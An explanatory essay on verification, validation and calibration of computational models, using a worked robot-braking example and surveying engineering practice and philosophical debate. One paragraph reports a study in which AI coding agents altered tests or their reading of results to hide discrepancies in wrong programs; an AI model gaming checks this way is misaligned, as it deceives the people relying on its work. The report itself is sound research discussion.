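# Verification, Validation and the Credibility of Environment Models

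## What verification and validation each ask

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers and scientists make on a computer model before they rely on its results. Verification checks whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the model's intended use. A model can pass either check and fail the other. The two words are near synonyms in ordinary English, and Roache (1998) concedes in *Verification of Codes and Calculations* that the choice of which word names which check was originally arbitrary.

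Verification and validation matter most where nobody can run the real experiment. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, give the examples of a catastrophic failure of a full-scale containment building at a nuclear power plant and a fire spreading through a high-rise office block. In such cases, simulation supplies much of the evidence, and somebody has to judge how far to trust it. A model's credibility is the trust that the evidence justifies for a given use.

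### From the world to a number

In an invented example, a warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s towards an obstacle and starts to brake when it is 0.8 m away. Will it stop in time?

The real situation contains a machine with tyres and brake pads, a load that may shift, and a floor with dust on it. An engineer first decides what to keep, say a single body that moves in a straight line and slows at a constant rate from the instant the brake engages. That description is the conceptual model, and it leaves out nearly all of these details. From it she derives an equation: a body with speed v and constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). She writes a program that evaluates the equation, enters v = 2 m/s and a = 4 m/s², and gets 0.5 m, so the robot stops with 0.3 m to spare. By the same equation, the robot stops safely, within 0.8 m, exactly when a is at least v²/(2 × 0.8), which is 2.5 m/s².

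Getting from equation to number is trivial for a robot this simple but hard for the flow of air over a wing, because the equations for conservation of mass, momentum and energy seldom have a solution that anyone can write down. The program instead divides space and time into small pieces and solves an approximate version of the equations. Even when the program contains no mistakes, its result differs from the true solution, and this difference is called numerical error.

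Each check falls between two of these steps. The Society for Computer Simulation, which published the first definitions of verification and validation, drew a triangle with reality, the conceptual model and the computerised model at its corners. Oberkampf and Trucano explain that verification runs along the side between the conceptual model and the computerised one, and validation along the side between the computerised model and reality. They set aside the third side, from reality to the conceptual model, which was called "qualification". In a 2012 report on the mathematics of the subject, the US National Academies divided verification further into code verification, which establishes whether the program correctly carries out the intended algorithms, and solution verification, which establishes how accurately those algorithms solve the equations in the case at hand.

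Validation compares a computed result with a measurement, and the computed result depends on every earlier modelling step. If the two disagree, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the inputs, the code or the measurement. If they agree, two errors may have cancelled each other out, which Oberkampf and Trucano warn can look just like a validated solution. Roache therefore wants engineers to finish verifying a code before they compare any of its output with experimental data.

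### The short formulas and the 1998 definitions

Most engineers learn that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Roache credits these slogans to Barry Boehm, a software engineer, and to Blottner's *Accurate Navier-Stokes results for the hypersonic flow over a spherical Nosetip*, which computed the same flow on three grids to estimate the error in each. Boehm's own questions were about products: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The *Verification and Validation* pages of MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, still introduce the subject with the slogans about equations.

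Roache says verification and validation are as distinct as mathematics and physics. To verify a code, a programmer states which equations it solves and then shows that its output approaches their solution as the grid gets finer. This requires no experiment, and the equations need not describe anything real. Validation can fail even when the code is correct. In Roache's example, a code that treats air as incompressible would give useless answers for a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound, because the user chose the wrong equations, not because the code was faulty. Roache therefore holds that nobody can validate a code itself, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. He says people who do not develop algorithms find this hard to accept and need frequent reminding.

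Engineers now cite the definitions in the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), which a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics produced after six years of debate. The guide defines verification as the process of determining that an implementation "accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model" and the solution to that model. It defines validation as the process of determining the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The committee took the definition of validation word for word from the US Defense Department's modelling office. It slightly changed the office's definition of verification because the accuracy of numerical solutions had not been a critical concern for the department's modellers.

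The phrase about intended uses means that a claim that a model is valid is incomplete without a stated use. The AIAA committee rejected any fixed level of accuracy for all simulations, and the 2012 National Academies report concluded that the use determines how close the computed values must come to the true ones. A planner choosing where to paint lanes on the warehouse floor could accept a 0.2 m error in stopping distance, but the person responsible for preventing collisions would want a much smaller error if there were only 0.3 m to spare.

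The use also determines which output to check. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* calls such an output a quantity of interest, a numerical characteristic of the system that matters to someone, typically because a decision depends on it. Oden, Moser and Ghattas (2010) point out that a model may be acceptable for some features of a phenomenon and inadequate for others, so modellers must name the quantity before they assess the model. The same model might estimate the average stress in a machine part well and the maximum stress badly. The robot's equation may give an excellent stopping distance, but it doesn't include brake temperature.

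The word "degree" in these definitions also matters. Each check yields a measured difference rather than a yes or no, and a person then decides whether the difference is tolerable. Neither check has a natural end, and the AIAA committee admitted that in practice budgets and intended uses determine when people stop. In the engineering sense, "validation" means only a known degree of agreement in known conditions. People have long disputed whether the name is fair for so limited an achievement, and Oden and colleagues themselves hold that a model can never be validated, only invalidated.

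### Calibration

The engineer may well have got her value of 4 m/s² from the robot. She could run ten stops from 2 m/s on the dry floor, find that the robot travels 0.5 m on average, and calculate the deceleration that would produce this distance. Working backwards from outputs to parameters is called calibration, or tuning. Oden and colleagues describe it as an inverse problem and add that the measurements are often not enough to determine the parameters, in which case the modeller must bring in further information.

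Calibration and validation both compare model output with data, so people confuse them. Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006) distinguish them by purpose in *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*. They say that calibration adjusts parameters to fit a set of data as closely as possible, while validation uses a comparison with data to quantify belief in the model's ability to predict. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, on a NASA site, includes a similar distinction and a warning that calibration improves agreement for one class of problems but may make a code less general.

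An engineer therefore cannot also use her calibration data as an independent test. If she set the deceleration to 4 m/s² so that the model would return 0.5 m, that result is no evidence for the model. A real test would be to predict something new, such as the stopping distance from 3 m/s, which the equation gives as about 1.13 m, and only then measure it. If the robot needs 1.4 m, the assumption of one constant deceleration is doubtful. She could retune the parameter to fit the new run, but Roache thinks "tuning" deserves its slightly bad reputation when every new data set requires it, though not when one setting works across many.

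### One error for each check

Suppose the programmer makes a slip and the code computes v²/(4a). Anyone can verify the code in a minute by entering v = 2 and a = 4 and comparing the output with a calculation by hand. The code will give 0.25 m, and the hand calculation will give 0.5 m.

Now suppose nobody makes it, and the engineer calibrates the faulty code on her ten stops. To reproduce 0.5 m, she has to set the deceleration to 2 m/s², half its true value. The wrong parameter cancels the wrong factor, so the code computes v²/8, as the correct formula does with the correct deceleration. Its predictions match the measured distances on this floor at every speed, including the fresh test at 3 m/s, so no comparison of stopping distances under these conditions will expose the error. The error shows up when someone enters a deceleration measured directly. If a technician finds that worn brakes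 deliver only 2 m/s² and enters that value, the code returns 0.5 m, but the robot needs 1 m and hits the obstacle.

A wet floor produces the opposite case. The code has no mistakes, the equation follows from the assumptions, and the program solves it accurately. But the tyres slip on this floor, and the robot slows at only 2 m/s². It would need 1 m to stop, has 0.8 m, and reaches the obstacle still moving at about 0.9 m/s. Checking the arithmetic again cannot reveal this error, so someone has to measure the robot's braking on a wet floor. If the robot will only ever work in a dry hall, the model may be adequate as it stands, because a model is judged by its intended use.

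### The same words in software engineering and in logic

Software engineers use the same two words differently. In verification, they check the program against its specification, a document describing what the program should do ("building the system right"). In validation, they check that the system meets the need that prompted someone to order it ("building the right system"). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted similar definitions. It defines verification as checking that the products of one phase of development meet the requirements set in the phase before. It defines validation as testing the finished program for compliance with its requirements, which is narrower than Boehm's question about the right product.

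Oberkampf and Trucano object that these definitions mean little until someone supplies the requirements, and that the definition of verification does not require accuracy. In 2002 they nevertheless recognised that the IEEE versions were more common in engineering as a whole, and expected the confusion to last, which it has. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) still warns students in a teaching module, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), that its concepts of verification and validation are distinctly different from those of systems engineering. It issued a separate standard to harmonise its own vocabulary, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), with a new edition due in 2027.

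Formal verification is stricter than either. It means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a specification. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the property to prove is stated in formal logic, and the proof concerns a formal description of the system. In model checking, one of the main techniques, a program examines every execution the description allows, whereas ordinary testing samples a few. Formal verification gives a yes-or-no answer, unlike in computational engineering.

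Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to the procedure: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ. The output is "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E. Otherwise it is "no", typically with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system and P is the property, and includes E to make the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. E might describe the operating system for software that controls a printer, or the floor and the obstacle for the robot. An environment model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system acts; AI researchers usually call it a "world model".

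For the robot, let E be the assumption that the floor allows some constant deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s², and let Φ be the requirement that the robot stops within 0.8 m. The answer is yes, as the algebra above proves. If E instead allows any deceleration from 1 m/s² upwards, the answer is no, with a counterexample in which the robot slides for 2 m, though the warehouse may contain no such floor. Verifiers often prefer an environment model that includes more behaviour than can really occur, because a "yes" then covers everything that can, but such a model also produces false alarms. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice, and they doubt that anyone could list all the variables such a model needs. Leaving out real behaviour is more dangerous, because bugs then go unnoticed, as *Sciduction*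 (2012) observes.

The procedure takes E as given and doesn't test whether it is true, so engineers still have to ask of the environment model what they ask of a simulation, whether it represents the world accurately enough for this use. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write a verification theorem as a conditional: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A system with such a proof can still go wrong because the assumptions are false or the requirements are badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible may keep dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Software engineers mostly use "validation" to mean checking the requirements, while computational scientists mostly use it to mean checking the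 assumptions.

The wet floor is a failure of the first kind. The theorem correctly states that a robot moving at 2 m/s with 0.8 m to go will stop in time if its deceleration is constant and at least 2.5 m/s², and no experiment can refute that. But the grip of a real warehouse floor varies from day to day, and the proof includes no measurement of it, so the proof alone can't establish how confident anyone should be that the robot will stop.

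## Checking that the equations are solved correctly

Most environment models have no formula like the one for the robot's stopping distance, so their programmers have to judge an answer without knowing the right one. For code verification, they test whether the program's output converges to the exact solution of the equations at the rate theory predicts. For solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in one run. A programmer can finish code verification before anyone uses the program, but users have to repeat solution verification for every new problem. Roache complains that buyers of commercial flow codes often expect a "really good code" to spare them this work.

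### Where numerical error comes from

Suppose the engineer had no formula for the robot and had to simulate the stop in short time steps of length Δt. The simplest way is the explicit Euler method, which assumes that the speed at the start of each step lasts for the whole step. It adds v × Δt to the distance, then subtracts a × Δt from the speed. With a speed of 2 m/s, a deceleration of 4 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, the speeds at the start of each step are 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 m/s. They add up to 6 m/s, which multiplied by 0.1 s gives a stopping distance of 0.6 m. The exact answer is 0.5 m.

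The robot slows down during each step, but the method doesn't account for this, so every step adds slightly too much distance. Engineers call this discretisation error because it comes from dividing continuous time or space into steps, and it occurs here even though nobody has made a mistake. Halving the step from 0.05 s to 0.025 s reduces the calculated distance from 0.55 m to 0.525 m.

The error halves each time the step halves because each step overshoots by aΔt²/2 and the robot takes v/(aΔt) steps to stop, which makes the total error vΔt/2. In general, the error for a small step or grid spacing h is roughly C × h^p, where C is a constant and the exponent p is the method's order of accuracy. Euler's method has order 1. With a second-order method, halving h cuts the error to a quarter.

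Two other errors can obscure this pattern. Many methods produce thousands of simultaneous equations, which the program solves by repeatedly improving a guess. Stopping too early leaves an iterative error. In an example from Roy's *Verification*, in which a fluid flows through a bed of packed spheres, the program had to iterate until the imbalance in its equations fell to about a millionth of its initial size to get the pressure gradient to within 0.01%. The other error, round-off, occurs because a computer stores only a limited number of digits, and it is usually small. Roy advises keeping both errors about a hundred times smaller than the discretisation error, because otherwise a test of the order means little.

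### Manufactured solutions

To measure the order directly, a programmer needs an exact solution to compare with. Textbook solutions tend to be for simple cases. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) reports that they cover only a small part of what a code for hypersonic flight has to handle. In the method of manufactured solutions, the programmer instead picks a solution and then alters the problem so that the solution satisfies it exactly.

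Suppose the engineer adds drag to the robot, so that it slows at 4 + v m/s². Her equation is dv/dt = −4 − v. She makes up a solution, say v = 2 + t². The solution only has to be smooth and involve every term of the equation, so it doesn't matter that a braking robot would never speed up like this. It does not satisfy her equation, because its rate of change is 2t while the right-hand side comes to −6 − t². She therefore adds the difference, t² + 2t + 6, to the right-hand side as a source term. The made-up solution satisfies the altered equation exactly, so after one second the speed should be 3 m/s.

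She then runs her Euler code on the altered equation. With steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 s, the result after one second is off by 0.0651, 0.0321 and 0.0159 m/s. The observed order is the logarithm of the ratio between successive errors, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the steps. It is 1.02 for the first pair and 1.01 for the second, close to the theoretical 1, so the code passes. If she had accidentally halved the drag term in the code, the error would have been 0.85 m/s with the longest step and would have risen towards 0.93 m/s as the steps shrank, because the code would have been converging to the solution of a different equation.

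The procedure is the same for equations that nobody can solve by hand. Roy applies it to steady heat conduction in a plate, with a made-up temperature pattern of sines and cosines around 400 K. On five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, the observed order approaches the theoretical value of 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) applies the same method to the equation solvers that supply rewards for training language models, and reports an order of 2.00 for a model of flow through porous material.

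Such tests can detect very small faults. Roache describes a commercial groundwater code in which a less accurate formula in a single corner cell reduced the whole calculation from second-order to first-order accuracy. *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) deliberately introduced an error of one part in a million into a boundary value. Higher-order methods exposed the error on coarser grids, because their discretisation error shrinks faster and stops masking it sooner. Roache also used such tests on about 1,800 lines of dense, program-generated Fortran that he thought impossible to check by reading.

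A test covers only the code it runs. In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Salari and Knupp claim that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and they used blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it can and cannot expose. Roache lists faults that may go undetected, including unusual combinations of options and a badly declared variable that gives correct results only when certain parameters are whole numbers. He doesn't expect a general theorem that a flow code is correct, but he claims verification "beyond a reasonable doubt" for the simple class of codes he tested.

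### Estimating the error in one run

In a real application there is no made-up answer to compare with, so the engineer has to estimate the error from the runs themselves. Suppose again that she doesn't know that the robot stops in 0.5 m and has only her three results. If each result equals the unknown exact value plus C × h^p, the exact value drops out when she subtracts one result from the next. The ratio of the two differences gives the order:

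p = ln[(0.6 − 0.55) / (0.55 − 0.525)] / ln 2 = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1

With the order in hand, she can estimate what the program would return if the steps shrank to nothing. Where r is the ratio between successive steps, here 2, the estimate is

0.525 + (0.525 − 0.55) / (r^p − 1) = 0.525 − 0.025 = 0.5 m

This is Richardson extrapolation. It gives the exact answer here because the robot's error is exactly proportional to the step. In most problems the error has further terms, which the formula leaves out.

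Roache therefore recommends reporting a band instead of a corrected answer. His grid convergence index multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, which is 1.25 for a careful study with three or more grids and 3 for a study with only two grids. For the robot, the index is 1.25 × 0.025, or about 0.031 m. The engineer would report 0.525 ± 0.031 m, a range from 0.494 to 0.556 m that contains the exact answer and ends well short of the obstacle at 0.8 m.

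The NPARC Alliance's tutorial *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* works through a case closer to what engineers meet in practice, the pressure recovery of a supersonic inlet. Three grids, each with twice the resolution of the last, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order of convergence is 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, which the tutorial attributes to uneven grids, shock waves and similar complications. Extrapolating to zero grid spacing gives 0.9713, and the grid convergence index is about 0.1%.

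Phillips and Roy (2014), in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, tested how often such bands contain the true answer, using about 1.6 million estimates, nearly all on flow problems with known exact solutions. Without a safety factor, the band was wide enough only 49.8% of the time. With two grids and a factor of 3, it was wide enough 95.2% of the time, against a usual target of 95%. A version with a factor of 1.25 throughout reached 92.6%. Using 1.25 only where the observed order was close to 2, and 3 everywhere else, brought coverage to 95.8%. These results come mostly from test problems with smooth solutions, and coverage may be lower for messier flows.

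All these formulas assume that the grid is fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. Lockard, of NASA, cites a 1998 review which found that the error in steady flow calculations often has to be as small as 0.1% before the expected order of convergence appears. The estimate is therefore least reliable on coarse grids, where the error is largest.

Models that learn from data are even harder to check in this way. According to *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), most neural networks have no known convergence rate to test against and no standard procedure for refinement. Their error often stops falling as they grow, because training settles on an imperfect solution. Developers usually measure only the error on data held back from training, which is insufficient according to the paper.

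### Faults in codes already in use

The best-known evidence that working scientific programs contain serious errors comes from oil exploration. Seismic packages turn echoes from underground rock into pictures that geologists use to decide where to drill. Competing companies had written their packages separately from the same published mathematics. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton and a colleague gave nine of these packages identical data between 1990 and 1994. A 46-page document specified every adjustable setting, and they compared the outputs after each of 14 standard processing steps.

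The packages agreed to about 0.001%, or six significant figures, just after reading the data. They agreed to only one or two figures by the time the pictures would have reached a geologist. Hatton later wrote in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that placing a well requires three. Experienced geoscientists confirmed that the differences could change their conclusions about the rock, and Hatton reckoned that a $20 million well could end up in the wrong place.

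Differences between computers can't explain the discrepancies, because a single package run on different machines had given results that agreed to four figures. Some outputs had shifted by one or two samples, a sign of a common programming mistake, counting from the wrong place in a list. Several times Hatton reported a discrepancy to the developers. Each time they found a fault, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. Some of the faults had gone unnoticed for years at companies with formal testing policies.

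Comparing programs with each other is a weaker check than comparing them with an exact solution. When nine packages disagree, at least eight are wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and packages that agree may share a mistake. Hatton found that the outputs converged as developers removed faults, but admitted that nobody could say what they were converging to. The experiment is more than thirty years old, though Hatton argued some two decades afterwards that the language and the testing methods were still in use and that the lessons probably still held.

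AI systems now write this kind of code too, and have similar trouble checking it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested 15 language models on 17 programming tasks in structural mechanics. The best model wrote correct code in 87.1% of single attempts. The researchers also examined 249 wrong programs that AI agents had submitted after a chance to run and revise them. In 28.5% of these, the agent's test contained the same error as its program. In 12%, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy.

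Results improved when a second model wrote the tests without seeing the source code. In one case, the first draft of a program matched an exact solution for evenly stretched material to about eleven decimal places but failed under other loads. The tester found that shifting the whole boundary sideways moved an interior point by the wrong amount, which helped the coder find an incorrect derivative. The best pairing had an estimated 88.8% probability of succeeding three times out of three, compared with 79.4% and 68.8% for its two models working alone in a single pass. The pair could also run and revise its code, so independent testing may not explain all of the improvement.

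A solver that works correctly will still produce wrong results if it is given the wrong problem. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write input files for MOOSE, an established simulation program. When the language models got feedback only on whether a file ran, 39 to 40% of the 220 cases ran but departed substantially from the physics the user had asked for. Refining the grid would not reveal such an error, because the results would converge to the solution of the wrong problem.

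### When two errors cancel

Perfect verification establishes only what the model implies. Even if the engineer reduces the numerical error to zero, she learns nothing about the wet floor, because neither the manufactured solution nor the shorter time steps involve a floor. A proof checker can certify some software more strictly than any convergence test, but it would not help her learn about the floor either.

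Comparing predictions with measurements can't replace verification, because a numerical error can cancel an error in the model. Suppose she takes the deceleration of 4 m/s² from the brake manufacturer, but on her floor the robot slows at only 3.33 m/s² and needs 0.6 m to stop from 2 m/s. The model's exact answer is 0.5 m, which is 0.1 m too short. Her program, with steps of 0.1 s, adds 0.1 m of numerical error and returns 0.6 m, which matches the measurement even though the model's deceleration is wrong.

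At 4 m/s the same program predicts 2.2 m, but the robot needs 2.4 m to stop. The numerical error grows in proportion to the speed and the modelling error in proportion to its square, so the two cancel only at 2 m/s. An obstacle 2.3 m away would look safe, but the robot would hit it.

The agreement can also mislead her about how to improve the program. If she shortens the steps to 0.025 s, the prediction at 2 m/s drops to 0.525 m, further from the measurement. She might well go back to the longer steps because they "fit the data". Three runs are enough to separate the two checks here, though some critics hold that nobody can fully separate them in complex models. The runs would have shown that the model's equations give 0.5 m, and she would have looked at the brakes and the floor to explain the missing 0.1 m.

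## Whether a model of the world can be validated at all

Once the engineer has controlled her numerical error, she can ask whether constant deceleration really describes her robot. Some critics hold that no test can settle such a question about anything outside mathematics. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) made the best-known case for this view. US agencies were then using computer models to assess a nuclear waste repository proposed for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The paper objected to official definitions such as the Department of Energy's, under which validation shows that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". That definition mentions neither a use nor a degree of accuracy.

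### The argument from open systems

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in its dictionary sense, to demonstrate that something is true. They hold that this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing left out of a statement can affect whether it holds. Their example is a writer who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer goes out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, since it didn't allow for such an event. Mathematical proofs are closed because mathematicians fix the meaning of every symbol, but natural systems are open.

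A hydrologist who models an aquifer needs to know how easily water passes through every part of the rock. She has measurements from only some places, and each usually covers a much smaller volume than one of the model's cells, which may be kilometres across. Drilling more holes would not solve the problem, because closely spaced holes can change the flow, and complete knowledge would require mining out the whole region. The measurements also depend on assumptions. Geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the surrounding water, though many rocks contain evidence that they have not.

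Every prediction depends on the model's equations together with many auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the modeller knows that something is wrong but often not what. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because a different set of equations and assumptions might have predicted the same result. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it affects even the robot. A second model might assume that the brake takes 0.1 s to engage and then slows the robot at 6.67 m/s². From 2 m/s, the robot would travel 0.2 m before the brake engages and 0.3 m afterwards, for a total of 0.5 m, which the engineer's model also predicts. Her ten stops fit both models equally well. A run at 3 m/s would separate them, since her model predicts 1.13 m and the other 0.98 m, but there would still be other models, not yet thought of, that fit all the results.

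Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a false model can also make correct predictions. Oreskes and colleagues hold that successful predictions can confirm a model only by degrees. Each one makes the model more probable, especially if the tests are many and varied, but never certain. On their view, an engineer can say that her model fits the observations well, or better than a named rival does, but not that she has validated it.

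The logical argument against validation is sound, but Oreskes and colleagues accept that it applies to every scientific hypothesis. It can't by itself show that an aquifer model deserves less trust than the law of gravity. That requires evidence of how such models perform, and they cite post-audits, in which hydrologists compare old forecasts with what happened. In a review of five post-audits, no model had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had either misconceived the aquifer or failed to foresee a change in conditions, and several had calibrated on records too short to cover the natural range. Five cases are few, but they are evidence of how reliable groundwater models are.

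### The dispute among hydrologists

Two years earlier, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) had reached a similar conclusion in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*. They argued from three case histories, of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California, that calibration produces no unique answer and that validation is futile. In their view, hydrologists can test a model and invalidate it but never prove it, and should stop using the words "validation" and "verification". The US Geological Survey asked its staff to adopt the suggested vocabulary, such as "model testing" and "history matching", in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), but added that the choice of word does not affect how much confidence a model deserves.

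Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied that nobody seriously doubts the conservation of mass or Darcy's law, the observed rule for how water flows through porous ground. The doubts concern the aquifer's geometry and parameter values. Modellers can test these by predicting data held back from calibration, and success increases confidence even if it cannot provide certainty. In *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, Andréassian (2023) recounts that Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that checking old predictions was useful, but insisted that the word "valid" misleads the public.

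Oreskes and colleagues call de Marsily's position commendably honest but doubt that the data stay held back. In practice, they say, the model usually matches those data poorly and the modeller adjusts the parameters again, so the supposed test becomes more calibration. They are criticizing how people carry out the test, and a modeller can meet that criticism by leaving the parameters alone and reporting the failure.

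### Tolerance and intended use

Roache dismissed the 1994 paper by Oreskes and colleagues as "worthless semantics" and complained that they had no intuitive concept of error tolerance or range of applicability. The complaint is unfair, because their notes discuss both. C. F. Tsang had proposed validating a model only for a particular process, site or range of conditions, and had allowed that modellers might need to relax a performance standard that no model could meet. Oreskes and colleagues answered that the parts of the model remain underdetermined even then, and asked who decides what is acceptable. Later in his article, Roache conceded that "mere semantics" can become vital in dealings with a regulator or in a NASA contract.

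Setting a tolerance answers part of the argument. Suppose the robot only ever brakes from speeds between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. Over that range, the engineer's model and the one with the delayed brake differ by about a centimetre at most. She has 0.3 m to spare, so she doesn't need to know which is right. Underdetermination does no harm as long as all the models that fit the data also agree, within the tolerance, wherever she will use them. At 4 m/s the same two models differ by 0.4 m, so she would need to know which is right.

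Even with a stated tolerance, the system remains open. Both models are wrong on the wet floor. Any claim about tomorrow's stops assumes that the floor will be as it was during the tests, and no number of runs on a dry floor can establish that. The problem is worst for models of nuclear waste repositories, which are meant to make predictions over periods so long that, as Oreskes and colleagues point out, the geology could change.

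Engineers openly set aside the question of whether a model is true. The AIAA's definition of validation, published four years after the paper in *Science*, is about how accurate a model is for a particular use. If an engineer's predictions were never off by more than 5 cm in twenty fresh stops from about 2 m/s on the dry floor, she can report that accuracy under this definition, but she can't claim that the robot really brakes at a constant rate. Andréassian likewise wants modellers to judge predictive power and explanatory power separately. He takes from the ecologist Hal Caswell the idea that scientists can accept a model as a predictor while rejecting it as a theory. Ptolemy's model of the planets, for example, made correct predictions using epicycles, which were the wrong explanation.

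### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that talk of "confirming the model" encourages it too. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. If people take one good result to confirm the whole model, they may also trust results that the simplifications have distorted. Parker would rather test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context if the people who use it there are very likely to achieve that purpose. A model with false assumptions can meet this definition.

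The context includes the users, their method and their circumstances, as well as what they are modelling. Very accurate equations may be too complex to explain anything to their users. A forecasting model may fail with one method of estimating the starting conditions, because it amplifies the errors that method leaves behind, yet succeed with a better method. A large error in one component does not always count against a model, since another component may reliably compensate for it.

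Evaluators can sometimes test adequacy directly, by checking a sample of actual uses. If the engineer picks 59 stops at random from the robot's ordinary work and her prediction is within tolerance every time, she can say with 95% confidence that her predictions fall outside tolerance in fewer than 5% of such stops. If the failure rate were 5%, 59 successes in a row would happen only 4.8% of the time. The inference holds only while the robot's ordinary work stays the same.

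Directly testing a model that predicts how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor would require a release that nobody wants. Scientists can check how well the model predicts the spread of other materials elsewhere, but if the terrain there is simpler, success is weak evidence that it would work at the reactor. Parker also describes a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. Its evaluators checked, among other things, whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether experts found its response to altered dikes plausible. They judged the model adequate, but Parker notes that they did not explain why these checks together were enough.

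Climate scientists have judged the same models differently depending on the quantity being estimated. Climate sensitivity measures how much the planet warms as carbon dioxide rises. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* reports that 10 of the 55 models in CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison, had sensitivities above 5 °C, while most earlier models were between 2 and 4.5 °C. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

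*Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (Swaminathan et al., 2024) reports that, in most regions, a model's climate sensitivity has little or no significant correlation with the changes it projects in heavy rainfall, drought and fire weather. A high sensitivity is therefore a poor reason to reject a model's rainfall projections, though those projections may still be wrong.

Joel Katzav objects that evaluators often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for a purpose such as predicting long-term climate change to within a stated margin. Parker agrees that this happens, and suggests that evaluators then consider an easier purpose, such as finding out which changes are real possibilities. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that the adequacy-for-purpose standard can work badly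 when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. The same difficulty could arise when developers release a simulation to users they have never met.

On Parker's view, the engineer could say that when her staff use the model for stops from 2 m/s on the dry floor, it is very likely to predict correctly whether this robot stops within 0.8 m.

### Whether the two checks can be separated

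The engineer could check her program before she compared its results with the robot. Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, denies that people who simulate complex systems can usually do the same. Jebeile and Ardourel quote his conclusion that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once" in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*. Winsberg argues that modellers can rarely show mathematically that the output of a complex nonlinear model is close to the equations' true solution. They instead try to show that the equations and numerical methods together give results reliable enough for the purpose, and much of their evidence comes from comparison with real data.

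Tuning makes verification and validation harder to separate. Suppose the engineer calibrates her program while it runs with steps of 0.1 s. The robot stops in 0.5 m, but the program adds 0.1 m of numerical error, so she has to compensate by setting the deceleration to 5 m/s² instead of the true 4 to match the robot. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), by Johannes Lenhard, argues that tuning is to some extent inevitable in complex simulations and that it breaks down the separation between their parts. Lenhard adds that modellers must choose parameter values before they can verify anything, so they can't finish verification before validation.

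Jebeile and Ardourel reply that this back-and-forth need not mix up the evidence. Once modellers have settled on the values, they can repeat each check separately. The engineer can keep her 5 m/s², shorten the steps and discover that the equation really gives 0.4 m. This is easy with a robot, but Winsberg is thinking of global climate models, for which he considers it almost certain that nobody can establish how the results relate to the ideal equations.

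The philosopher Margaret Morrison thinks that Winsberg exaggerates. She points to established verification techniques, such as manufactured solutions, which expose mistakes in the code. Estimating numerical error is a separate task, and she concedes that discretisation error is hard to estimate. Jebeile and Ardourel also point to the Lax theorem. It guarantees that a consistent numerical method for a linear finite-difference model converges to the exact solution if and only if the method is stable. A method is consistent if the error it makes in one step vanishes as the steps shrink, and stable if its results stay within fixed bounds. But Winsberg's claim is about nonlinear models, which the theorem does not cover.

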